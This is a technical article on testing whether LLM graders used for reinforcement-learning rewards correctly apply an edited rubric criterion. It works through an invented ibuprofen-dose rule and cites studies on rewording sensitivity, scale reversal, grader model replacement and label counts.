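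The edited sentence itself can also lead a grader to keep applying the old rule. The new medication criterion begins with the entire old one, "The response gives no medication doses", and then adds the exception. A grader that gives most weight to the first clause will keep failing every response that gives a dose. None of these studies isolates the effect of leftover text, either in other criteria or within the edited sentence, so both effects remain plausible inferences. DynaGuard's behaviour after a single rule was deleted is consistent with an effect of leftover text but has other explanations.

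### Running the grader with the old text, the new text and no criterion

The developer in the medication example already runs the grader on the tuning answers with the old sentence and again with the new one. A third run, without the criterion, shows how the grader would use its own judgement. For this run, the developer can replace the criterion with a general question, such as whether the response handles medication appropriately. Leaving a blank could be misleading, because the guard models that Li and colleagues tested called nearly everything safe when the prompt contained no rules.

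For the 200 mg answer, the correct verdict is "fail" under the old sentence and "pass" under the new one. The most informative patterns are these:

| Old text | New text | No criterion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The new sentence overrode the grader's own judgement |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Both verdicts are right, but the second might come from the grader's own judgement |
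| Fail | Fail | Pass | Something in the prompt causes the failure, such as the sentence's first clause, an old example or another criterion |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The grader's own judgement may be overriding the rule |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The grader wasn't enforcing the old rule either |

The second pattern is likely to be common, because a capable model would probably rate the packet dose of ibuprofen as good advice anyway. To find out whether such a grader applies the exception, the developer needs answers on which the rule and ordinary medical judgement differ. The amoxicillin answer from the previous section works because 500 mg three times a day is a normal dose of a prescription drug. If the grader passes that answer without a criterion and fails it under the new sentence, the new sentence caused the change.

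When all three verdicts are "fail", the developer can run the grader a fourth time with the rule reversed to "The response gives at least one medication dose." If the grader still fails the 200 mg answer, it isn't applying any rule about doses, much like Qwen2.5-7B in the reversal experiment. If it passes the answer, it can follow a plain instruction over its own judgement, and the wording of the new exception is the more likely problem.

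The 800 mg answer needs the same three runs, but it should fail under both the old and new sentences. If the grader fails it under the old sentence, passes it under the new one and fails it without a criterion, the new sentence caused the error, probably because the grader checked "over-the-counter" and skipped "printed on the label". If the grader also passes the answer without a criterion, the exception may have led it to stop applying the rule and use its own judgement.

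Running each of the three prompts once isn't enough. If the grader gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, all three verdicts will be the usual ones for only 73% of answers, and the other 27% will show a misleading pattern. Running each prompt five times and taking the majority verdict reduces that to about 3%, if the runs vary independently.

Suppose the tuning set contains 35 changed-verdict cases, and the grader handles 22 of them correctly. Nine others show "fail, fail, pass" and four show "fail, fail, fail". Removing an old example from the prompt turns six of the nine into passes, and removing the criterion about referring dose questions to a pharmacist fixes the other three. The developer can then delete or relabel the example and reword the criterion so that it doesn't conflict with the new rule. The four remaining cases need a different fix, such as having the grader reason before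 it gives a verdict.

### Replacing old examples and rewriting the sentence

Removing outdated examples is the easiest remedy, and Lu and colleagues built a moderation system, CaseLaw, around keeping examples up to date. For each new post, CaseLaw retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library. Each retrieved post that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current rating, and the rating with the most votes wins. No language model interprets the policy at this stage. When the policy changes, moderators correct the ratings of the affected posts in the library, and the votes change accordingly.

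CaseLaw's average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% after the policy change. That stability depends on a great deal of expert labelling. Macro F1 was 83.8% with the full library of 40,000 posts but 64.0% when the researchers reduced it to 1,000. A developer with 200 labelled answers can't copy the system, but can check every example in the grader's prompt after each edit, relabel those that the edit affects and remove any that no longer illustrate the rule.

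The developer can also reword the new sentence so that it no longer contains the old rule. "Every medication dose in the response is printed on the label of an over-the-counter product, and a response without doses passes" means the same as the version with an exception, but it doesn't begin by forbidding all doses. This is only a suggestion to try on the tuning answers, since new wording can introduce new errors.

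### Letting the grader reason first

In these tests, reasoning before the verdict helped every untrained model that researchers compared with and without it, but results were mixed for models trained to follow changing policies.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes after the broken rule is deleted, Qwen3-4B | 64% | 82% |
| Both image verdicts right, Qwen3.5-4B | 4.4% | 17.8% |
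| Both image verdicts right, Qwen3.5-35B | 18.6% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy under changed rules, SingGuard | 72.0% | 74.2% |
| Average F1 on images, PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 64.6% |

For the last row, Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard with and without reasoning, and the version that gave its verdict directly did better. They suggest that training the model directly on the final verdict helps more than training it to produce explanations. A grader not trained for changing rules doesn't have that advantage, so reasoning is still worth trying.

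Reasoning makes graders slower. SingGuard took 0.43 seconds per example without reasoning and 7.28 seconds with it, and Qwen3.5-4B went from about 0.1 seconds per image to 20 seconds. The extra time adds up quickly in reinforcement learning, where a grader may judge 16 answers to every question against a dozen criteria. As a compromise, a grader that judges criteria separately could use reasoning only for the edited one.

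### Training the grader on changed rules

Developers who train their own grader can show it the same content under different rules. *SingGuard* builds such data from existing examples by widening or narrowing a rule, adding an exemption or changing the evidence the rule requires, and then working out the new label. A model can't learn these examples by memorizing which content is bad, because the same content appears with different labels.

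Under changed rules, SingGuard's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard caught 57.0% of normally safe content that a new rule forbade, while Qwen3-VL-8B caught 38.0%. But SingGuard was slightly less accurate on normally unsafe content that the rules now allowed, at 72.2% against 73.8%. The accuracy gap between normally safe and normally unsafe content was about 20 points for both models when the rules allowed the content. When the rules forbade it, the gap was 14 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 19 for SingGuard. The extra training made the model more likely to enforce a written prohibition but no less dependent on the standard list of harms. On this benchmark, it did not improve accuracy for edits that add an exception, such as the medication rule.

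The training method in PolicyShiftGuard deals with this more directly. Ordinary training corrects the verdict on each prompt separately. Song and colleagues added a penalty for matched pairs in which one policy blocks an image and the other allows it:

penalty = max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the allowing policy))

The score measures how strongly the model favours the verdict "unsafe", and m is a margin that the researchers choose. Suppose m is 1, and the model scores an image 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the allowing one. The difference is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.8, and training pushes the two scores apart. The penalty disappears once they differ by at least 1. A model that gives the image the same score under both policies always receives the full penalty, however confident it is.

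The pairs of prompts didn't help without this penalty. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the additional prompts without the penalty, its average F1 fell from 72.9% to 59.2%. When they included the penalty, it rose from 72.9% to 76.9%.

On policies the model hadn't met in training, which matter most for a future edit, the share of pairs with both verdicts right rose from 57.5% to 70.4%. On the kinds of policy it had met, the share fell from 83.1% to 73.8%. The researchers also tried randomizing the order and names of the policies, but this didn't produce the same gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the share of pairs right on unfamiliar policies by 9.7 points compared with ordinary training.

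The evidence covers images and English policies in a fairly uniform style, so a text grader might respond differently. A developer could still build similar training pairs for a rubric by including the 200 mg answer twice, once with the old sentence and the label "fail" and once with the new sentence and the label "pass". The developer would also need pairs from many other criteria and would have to keep the test answers out of training. DynaGuard shows that a model designed for changing policies may still not follow a change, so the developer should delete a rule and check the verdicts before relying on any such model. Training only on the new medication rule would probably teach the grader this edit, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that it would then lose more accuracy at the next one.

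## How far do verdicts move when only the phrasing changes?

Editing a rubric can change a grader's verdicts even when the rule stays the same. Suppose the developer in the medication example rewrites "The response gives no medication doses" as "No medication doses appear in the response." The correct verdict for each response stays the same, but some of the grader's verdicts will probably change. The new wording may cause some of these changes, but the grader also sometimes gives a different verdict when it runs again with the old wording. If the developer also switched to a newer grader model, that will cause other changes.

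The previous section covered graders that fail to apply a real rule change. Graders can also have the opposite fault, where verdicts change even though the rule hasn't. The developer can trace these shifts by changing one thing at a time and counting the verdicts that differ.

| Comparison | What differs | Possible causes of changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Old text, run twice | Nothing | Noise |
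| Old text and a rewording with the same meaning | Phrasing | Noise, phrasing |
| Old text and new text | Phrasing and rule | Noise, phrasing, rule |
| Old grader and new grader, same text | Model | Noise, model |

Comparing the grader's verdicts across phrasings shows only whether they agree with each other. This needs no expert labels, but it can't show whether any verdict is right.

### Measuring the grader's noise first

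Self-agreement is the share of responses on which a grader repeats its verdict when given the identical prompt again. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured it for 25 graders on four tasks. Self-agreement ranged from 63% to 100% across graders and tasks, although all but one of the graders ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output.

The developer subtracts this noise from the change that a new text appears to cause. For a pass-or-fail criterion, suppose the grader passes a response with probability p under the old text and q under the new one. Two runs of the old text then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the new text with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each text disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two rerun figures from the last one leaves

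excess disagreement = (p − q)²

If the grader always passed a response before the edit and always fails it afterward, the excess is 1. If its pass rate on that response falls from 70% to 50%, the excess is only 0.04. The excess can therefore be close to zero even when an edit has moved a noisy grader's pass rate by 20 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 became a less reliable grader even as the gap between its self-agreement and its agreement across wordings shrank. When they called the model directly to rate summaries for coherence, it agreed with itself 99.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 79.2% of the time across two wordings, a gap of 20.6 percentage points. When they ran the same items in batches of 50 through an agent harness, software that operates a model as an agent, the two figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%, a gap of 12.4 points.

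They report the loss but do not interpret it when self-agreement is below 90%, which ruled out 11 of 98 combinations of grader and task. A developer should do the same and measure self-agreement in the software that will run the grader during training.

### Rewording the instructions

JudgeSense contains 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Each item comes with two instructions that are worded differently but meant to ask the same thing. In one pair for judging facts, the instructions begin "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and both require a yes or no answer. The grader judges each item four times, twice with each wording.

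| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording, beyond noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judge whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the response that people preferred | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

The five-point scale explains much of the 18.1-point loss on coherence. Merging ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" cut the loss to 7.4 points. That favours pass-or-fail criteria for rubrics that developers expect to edit. Even so, a loss of 3 to 7 points is about as large as the effect of many real edits. In the earlier invented example, the medication exception changes the correct verdict on 5% of ordinary answers.

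Graders differed a great deal. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points and Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. Using a larger model doesn't reliably help, since the largest of three Qwen3 models, ranging from 8 to 32 billion parameters, was not consistently the steadiest.

The smaller losses are less certain. Several graders came from the same companies and probably share habits, so they aren't fully independent evidence. After allowing for this, the researchers could show a loss clearly above 2 points, their threshold for a difference that matters, only for coherence and factual judgement. They tested no OpenAI models. They also didn't have independent people check that the paired wordings ask for the same judgement, so part of the loss may come from small differences in meaning.

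That last problem partly led the researchers to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark. One "paraphrase" had reversed what a yes meant, which made every grader look less stable than it was. A developer using the checklist that Weng and colleagues applied to rewritten policies would catch the same kind of mistake in their own control rewording.

### Renumbering the levels

The order of a scale's numbers shouldn't matter as long as each number has a clear description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing scales, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent" while the criteria stayed the same. They then subtracted each reversed score from 6, so a grader that followed the descriptions would end up with the same score both times.

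Seven graders scored responses from five benchmarks, giving 35 combinations. In 34 of them, reversing the scale lowered agreement more than rerunning the original prompt did. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one benchmark, where the two losses were equal. The extra loss from reversing the scale exceeded 2 points in 30 combinations. The largest, 33.3 points, came from Gemma-4-31B on a benchmark with a ten-point scale, where exact agreement is harder anyway.

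The comparison between Gemma and GPT-5.4 on summaries shows why the rerun is necessary:

| Grader | Agreement after reversing the scale | Self-agreement | Loss due to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.8% | 97.7% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 86.2% | 4.2 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 look equally robust in the first column, but their disagreements have different causes. Gemma almost always gives the same score when rerun, so nearly all its disagreement comes from the numbering. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement is noise, so averaging several runs would help it but do little for Gemma.

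The measured effect of an edit also depends on the baseline. When Kim and colleagues reran GPT-4o-mini on summaries, it agreed with itself 90.2% of the time with the normal scale and 86.6% with the reversed one. Agreement between the two scales was 65.0%, which is 25.2 points below the first baseline and 23.4 below the average of both. An edit can make a grader less consistent as well as change its verdicts, so the developer should rerun the new text as well as the old.

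For most graders, rewording changed verdicts least on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and most on coherence or relevance. Kim's group hypothesizes that rewording matters less when the grader can check a criterion against something other than its own judgment. Their own data include a counterexample, since safety ratings changed a lot despite fairly explicit criteria. If the hypothesis is right, rewording should change verdicts on "the dose is printed on the label" less than verdicts on "explains the risks clearly".

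One partial remedy is to score each response in both directions and average the results. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, usually slightly, but it doubles the number of grader calls.

The study covers numbered scales, not pass-or-fail verdicts. A similar reversal can happen with those when an author changes "The response avoids giving doses" to "The response gives doses" and makes "true" the bad answer. Developers should test this change as a separate edit.

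### Locking the text that the grader reads

Some instability arises because the grader interprets the rubric anew each time it reads it. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent this with a system called RULERS. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist, with descriptions of the score boundaries and rules about what counts as evidence. Software then stores the result with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and gives the grader this same version for every response. The grader must also support its decisions with evidence from the response. A statistical step then uses 200 human-scored examples to align the grader's scores with human scores.

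With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the researchers compared the original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a reworded version. RULERS' agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady across all three. Agreement shifted more for methods that relied more directly on the raw rubric, although the difference was small where the rubric was short and simple. The test measured overall agreement, so it would miss changes in individual verdicts that cancelled out.

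They also removed the locking step and kept the rest. Agreement fell on all four datasets:

| Dataset | With locking | Without locking |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Text written from structured data | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The figures are quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large score differences more heavily than small ones. Each drop is smaller than twice its likely sampling error, so no single dataset is conclusive, though all four show a drop.

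Hong and colleagues didn't test what happens when somebody edits a locked rubric. A model writes the checklist and may not write the same one twice, so if the developer changes one sentence of the rubric and regenerates the whole checklist, the wording of other items may change too. It is safer to edit the affected items by hand and lock the checklist again. Locking also preserves mistakes. If the medication rule doesn't name a country, the locked checklist may omit the country for every response.

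### Which edits bring graders closer to people?

Developers often reword a criterion because they want the grader's verdicts to move closer to the experts', and some kinds of rewording do this better than others. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds using existing human ratings. The human raters had worked from the original rubrics and only the grader received edited ones, so the setup closely resembles a clarifying edit.

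The graders, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, are both well behind current models. They scored school essays and judged how well responses followed instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task and prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Essay word choice, all criteria in one call | 0.439 | 0.527 |
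| Essay word choice, one call per criterion | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| Essay word choice, one call per criterion, with examples and context | 0.554 | 0.507 |
| Following instructions, all criteria in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Following instructions, one call per criterion | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Following instructions, one call per criterion, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking each yes-or-no question in a separate call made the biggest difference on the instruction-following task. When the graders answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes", and separate calls brought the pattern of answers closer to people's. On essays, the advantage was less consistent. Across both graders, separate calls were significantly better in 17 of 26 comparisons and significantly worse in 4, all with GPT-4o.

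When the grader judged each criterion in a separate call, adding three scored examples and extra context helped GPT-4o on all 13 essay criteria. The same additions helped Llama significantly on only two criteria and hurt it on three, so whether adding examples helps depends on the grader. It also depends on the type of example. In the instruction-following task, each response has its own list of questions, and examples that answered other questions made little difference when the grader judged criteria separately.

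More scored examples didn't always improve agreement. The original essay rubrics came with 10 to 18 scored essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on one essay task from 0.437 to 0.387 but raised it on another from 0.629 to 0.644. This may be because the first task's examples included explanations of the scores and the second's didn't.

Huynh and colleagues also conclude that complicated rubrics tend to lower agreement. With GPT-4o, splitting the most complicated essay rubric into separate criteria gave slightly higher agreement on most criteria than using a single overall mark, while the simpler rubrics mostly did better with the overall mark. With Llama, the overall mark gave higher agreement even on the complicated rubric. The human scores for the criteria also come from a different dataset than the human overall marks, so this part of the evidence is thin.

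Kendall's tau compares only rankings, so it can miss changes that matter for training. A grader that became uniformly stricter would fail many more answers, but its ranking and its tau would stay the same. After an edit, the developer should check the pass rate as well as the ranking.

### Editing one criterion can change verdicts on others

When one criterion is edited, the others in the same prompt also need rechecking. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, measures how much the surrounding criteria affect a grader's verdicts. The researchers compared the grader's verdicts on each criterion judged alone with its verdicts on the same criteria judged together.

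On medical conversations from HealthBench, with up to ten criteria each, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria when only the phrasing changed, but every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Noise doesn't explain this, because all the models repeated their own verdicts at least 98% of the time. The 36% is a rough figure, since the test portion seems to have held only about 50 conversations. It is consistent with the 88.7%, though, because ten independent criteria that each matched at that rate would all match in about 30% of conversations.

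The researchers also varied the set of criteria, using research questions with answers scored from 0 to 4. When they only shuffled the order of the criteria, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores in 26% of cases. When they added criteria from unrelated conversations, Qwen3-32B kept all its scores in 20%. Qwen3-32B's scores for criteria judged alone and judged together differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

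Part of the reason may be that the grader writes its analysis of the criteria one after another. In ten examples, the researchers measured which parts of the text the model drew on, and found that its analysis of later criteria drew noticeably on its analysis of earlier ones. If that happens here, a harsher reading of the edited medication rule could also make the grader harsher on the criteria below it.

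The researchers in this study changed which criteria appeared and in what order, but not their wording, so rewording one line could have a smaller effect. The developer can measure that effect without new labels. Suppose the rubric has three criteria besides the medication rule. The edit doesn't change the correct verdicts on those three, so the grader's verdicts on them should change no more often than they do on a rerun with the same rubric. If 2% of those verdicts change on a rerun and 7% change after the edit, the edit has affected how the grader applies the other three criteria.

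Judging each criterion in its own call removes the problem but takes 192 calls instead of 16 for 16 answers and 12 criteria. It doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the reference, Qwen3-32B agreed with it on 83.0% of criteria when judging them separately and 81.5% when judging them together, but Qwen3-8B agreed on 72.9% separately and 77.3% together.

A developer who needs the cheaper single call can also train the grader to judge each criterion as it would if it saw that criterion alone. The researchers used no human labels for this training. For Qwen3-8B on the research questions, the share of cases where every score matched rose from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, the training made no difference. Either remedy changes the grader, so the developer should adopt it and measure a new baseline before editing the rubric.

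### Replacing the grader model

Switching to a new grader model can change verdicts more than any rewording. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept the prompt fixed and replaced three open models with their successors. The old and new versions scored the same research proposals, derived from machine learning conference submissions.

The three replacements went wrong in different ways. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 showed no clear overall shift from Gemma 3, but it was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each one. Switching to the new version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Rerunning the same version also changes the ranking, and the researchers estimated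 that the new version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The researchers recommend testing a new grader with about 200 calls before it scores anything important. If most scores land on one value, the developer shouldn't use the new grader. If it changes the ranking of responses more than a rerun would, the developer has to score the old responses again. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, a correction fitted on labelled examples is enough. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two further replacements. In one, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the test set. A larger rescoring confirmed the shift, which was 0.73 standard deviations there.

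The Mistral case also shows why the developer shouldn't change the grader and the rubric in one step. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, Mistral Small 3.2 recovered part of the score range it had lost, but the rewording had no effect on version 3.1. The developer therefore can't assume that a rubric edit tested on the old grader will have the same effect on the new one.

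It is better to replace the grader first and check the new one with the old rubric, against the expert labels that still match it. Once the new grader passes, the developer edits the rubric and runs the comparisons again. If both changes have to go out together, the developer needs to run all four combinations of old and new grader with old and new rubric. The two that use the old grader have to run before the provider withdraws that model.

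### An example: 6% changed, 4% would have changed anyway

Suppose the developer runs the grader on 2,000 ordinary answers. In this invented example, two runs under the old medication rule give different verdicts on 4% of the answers, as do two runs under the new rule. A run under the old rule and a run under the new rule differ on 6%.

The extra 2 points are probably real, since they amount to 40 verdicts, about three times the likely sampling error. With 200 answers, the same percentages would be 12 changed verdicts against 8, a difference that could easily be chance. Because this comparison needs no experts, the developer can run it on thousands of answers.

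It would be a mistake to conclude that the edit affected only 2% of answers. Two quite different situations produce the same percentages:

| | Edit flips a few answers for certain | Edit tilts many borderline answers |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | 2% of answers go from always failing to always passing, and another 8% are coin tosses under both rules | 10% of answers go from passing 28% of the time to passing 72% of the time |
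| Verdicts that differ on a rerun | 4% | 4% |
| Verdicts that differ between rules | 6% | 6% |
| Changes from fail to pass | 4% | 5.2% |
| Changes from pass to fail | 2% | 0.8% |
| Rise in the pass rate | 2 points | 4.4 points |

When the grader is rerun with the same rubric, about as many verdicts should change from pass to fail as from fail to pass. After an edit that only loosens a rule, more verdicts should change from fail to pass than the reverse, and the difference, as a share of all verdicts, is the rise in the pass rate.

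The developer also can't credit the 2 points to the new rule yet. In JudgeSense, rewording alone led to a 5.7-point drop on a yes-or-no task. The developer should therefore also test a rewording of the old rule, preferably two or three, since any one might change unusually many verdicts. If the rewordings change about 4% of verdicts, phrasing has little effect and the new rule is the more likely cause. If they also change about 6%, the new wording alone may explain the 2 points. Prompt length can matter too. When Zhang and Yang added irrelevant facts to their prompts, the gap between old and new graders changed at least as much as when they added relevant ones.

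The size of the change also helps show whether the grader applied the edit. If packet doses make up 5% of ordinary answers, as in the earlier example, a grader that applied the exception perfectly would change about 9% of its verdicts, 5% due to the rule and 4% due to noise. A total of 6% suggests that the grader missed many of the answers the edit was meant to allow.

Without labels, the developer can't tell which of the 120 changed verdicts are noise. Grading each of those answers five times under each rule would separate the steady changes from the wavering ones, which are good candidates for expert review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested a related idea with panels of graders that chose between two responses. It scored each decision for risk by combining the panel's uncertainty with its sensitivity to changes such as swapping the order of the responses.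 On one set of chatbot comparisons, the panel was wrong 34% of the time overall but 20% of the time on the half with the lowest risk. Simpler measures of uncertainty lowered the error rate to between 22% and 25%, so most of the benefit comes from measuring how unsure the graders are.

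## How many expert labels make the check credible?

The number of expert labels needed depends on the claim. Checking only whether the grader's scores respond to an edit may take just 14 labels, if the answers are well chosen. Showing that the grader agrees with experts 90% of the time, to within two percentage points, takes about 860. In the medication example, the grader matched the pharmacists on 91 of 100 test answers, and those 100 labels support some claims about the new rule much better than others.

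### What a count of correct verdicts can support

A sample gives only an estimate of the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated so that if the sampling were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true rate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares ways of calculating it in simulated AI evaluations with 15 to 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail data. Unlike the simplest textbook formula, the Wilson interval still gives a sensible range when a small sample contains no errors.

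| Result | Agreement | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 answers | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 answers | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Medication test, all 100 answers: 91 right | 91% | 84% to 95% |
| Its changed-verdict cases: 33 of 35 | 94% | 81% to 98% |
| Its ordinary answers: 25 of 25 | 100% | 87% to 100% |
| Its near misses that deserve a fail: 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |

Quadrupling the number of labels makes the interval about half as wide. The 91% comes from a deliberately difficult set, so its interval doesn't apply to everyday traffic. Only the 25 ordinary answers represent that traffic, and even a perfect score on them is consistent with an error rate of 13%.

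The most worrying result in the table is based on the fewest labels. The grader passed 7 of the 20 near misses it should have failed, so its true rate of wrong passes on such answers could be from 18% to 57%. Even 18% is too high for training, so the developer doesn't need more labels to decide to repair the grader. Showing that a repair had lowered the rate from 18% to 10% would take several hundred labels.

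Some claims set a limit on the error rate instead of estimating it. Suppose the developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the grader is wrong on fewer than 5% of answers. A grader with an error rate of exactly 5% would get 59 answers in a row right with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 correct verdicts out of 59 are just enough. If the developer wants to allow for some errors, the set has to be larger:

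| Errors allowed | Labels needed to put the error rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 4 | 181 |

The smallest of these tests, which allows no errors in 59 labels, has about a 70% chance of rejecting a grader that is wrong on only 2% of answers. With 181 labels and four errors allowed, the same grader would pass about 70% of the time. The developer should choose the number of labels beforehand, because adding more after each error until the result looks good gives a bad grader extra chances to pass.

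The developer can use the same arithmetic to choose the number of changed-verdict cases. If the grader misses the edit on 20% of them, 14 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The same chance requires 29 cases if the miss rate is 10% and 59 if it is 5%. When an edit changes the correct verdict on 5% of ordinary answers, finding 14 such cases by random sampling takes about 280 labels on average, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure of finding 14 needs a little over 400. Choosing the cases deliberately, as in the three-part validation set described earlier, reduces this to 14 labels, or a few more if the experts reject some of the cases.

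### Comparing two wordings on the same answers

Often the developer wants to compare two wordings of the rubric, for example to learn whether clarifying a criterion has made the grader more accurate. If the grader judges the same 100 answers under both, the answers it gets right both times or wrong both times don't help to choose between them. McNemar's test therefore counts only the answers the grader judged correctly under exactly one wording. If the wordings were equally good, each of those correct verdicts would be equally likely to come from either one.

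Suppose the grader is right on 85 answers under the old text and 91 under the new one. Two different patterns can produce that gain:

| | Few verdicts changed | Many verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right now | 7 | 15 |
| Right before, wrong now | 1 | 9 |
| p-value from McNemar's test | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither wording were better. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gain in the first column but quite a plausible one in the second. The figures use the "mid-p" version that Arawjo recommends, which gives the observed split half weight because the exact version is overcautious with small counts. A developer who ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate samples would get 0.19 in both cases and miss the difference between them.

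When an edit changes the policy, the correct verdict changes for some answers, so the test should use only the cases where it stays the same. The medication test has 40 such cases near the boundary. Suppose the grader was right on all 40 under the old wording, which only required it to spot a dose, and is wrong on 7 under the new one. The edit has then broken seven verdicts and fixed none, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.008. Forty labels are enough here because every change goes in the same direction.

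Comparing many wordings on a few answers is much less reliable. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small model sorted 120 support tickets with known correct categories, using eight different prompts. About 43% of the time, the prompt that scored highest on a random 20 tickets was not the best one. A properly calibrated test on 20 tickets could hardly tell the prompts apart. With 80 tickets, it ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

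*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many more labels are needed as the number of candidates grows. The paper studies how to combine several graders, but choosing among rubric wordings poses the same selection problem. The possible loss from choosing the best-scoring candidate is at most proportional to √(log(number of candidates) ÷ number of validation labels). By this formula, choosing among ten wordings takes about 3.3 times as many labels as choosing between two. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, so fewer labels may be enough.

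### Several labels on one answer

If three pharmacists each label the same 100 answers, the 300 labels are not independent. When the grader misgrades an answer on which the pharmacists agree, that one mistake produces three disagreements. Calculating the interval as if there were 300 answers would therefore give too narrow a range, which at 90% agreement would be 86% to 93%.

Statisticians allow for this by working out an effective number of labels:

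effective number = labels ÷ (1 + (labels per answer − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how similar the results are within one answer. If it is 0.8, the 300 labels give as much information as about 115 independent labels, and the interval widens to 83–94%. If it is 1, they give as much as 100.

Repeated runs of the grader on one answer don't count as separate answers, and neither do close variants of that answer. Fourteen answers that recommend 200 mg of ibuprofen in slightly different words are almost one case, and a grader that grades them all correctly may still misgrade answers about paracetamol.

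### Correcting the pass rate for the grader's errors

After training on the new reward, the developer may want to report how often the assistant meets the medication rule. The share of answers that the grader passes is a biased figure, because the grader fails some good answers and passes some bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

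true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader passes 80% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated share of answers that deserve a pass is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or about 83%. At that share, the grader would correctly pass 75% of all answers (90% of 83%) and wrongly pass another 5% (30% of 17%), which adds up to the original 80%.

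That correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out when most answers are good. If the same grader passed only 40% of answers, the true pass rate would be about 17%. The raw pass rate therefore overstates a weak model's performance the most, which can hide much of its later progress.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from expert labels, and Lee and colleagues give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Suppose 0.90 and 0.70 come from 100 answers that deserve a pass and 100 that deserve a fail. Even if the grader judges an unlimited number of new answers, the interval around the 83% estimate runs from about 76% to 94%.

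In one example from their paper, 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 points. The example uses the same sensitivity and specificity, but its observed pass rate is 30%, which implies that almost no answer truly passes. At more typical pass rates, 200 labels give a wider interval.

Dividing the labels unevenly helps a little. Lee and colleagues show that the best ratio of failing to passing answers is roughly

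(1 ÷ observed pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) ÷ (1 − sensitivity))

Here the ratio of fails to passes is 0.25 × √3, or 0.43, so 200 labels should cover about 60 fails and 140 passes. This split narrows the interval from 18 points to about 16. They suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind, because the developer doesn't know the sensitivity and specificity in advance.

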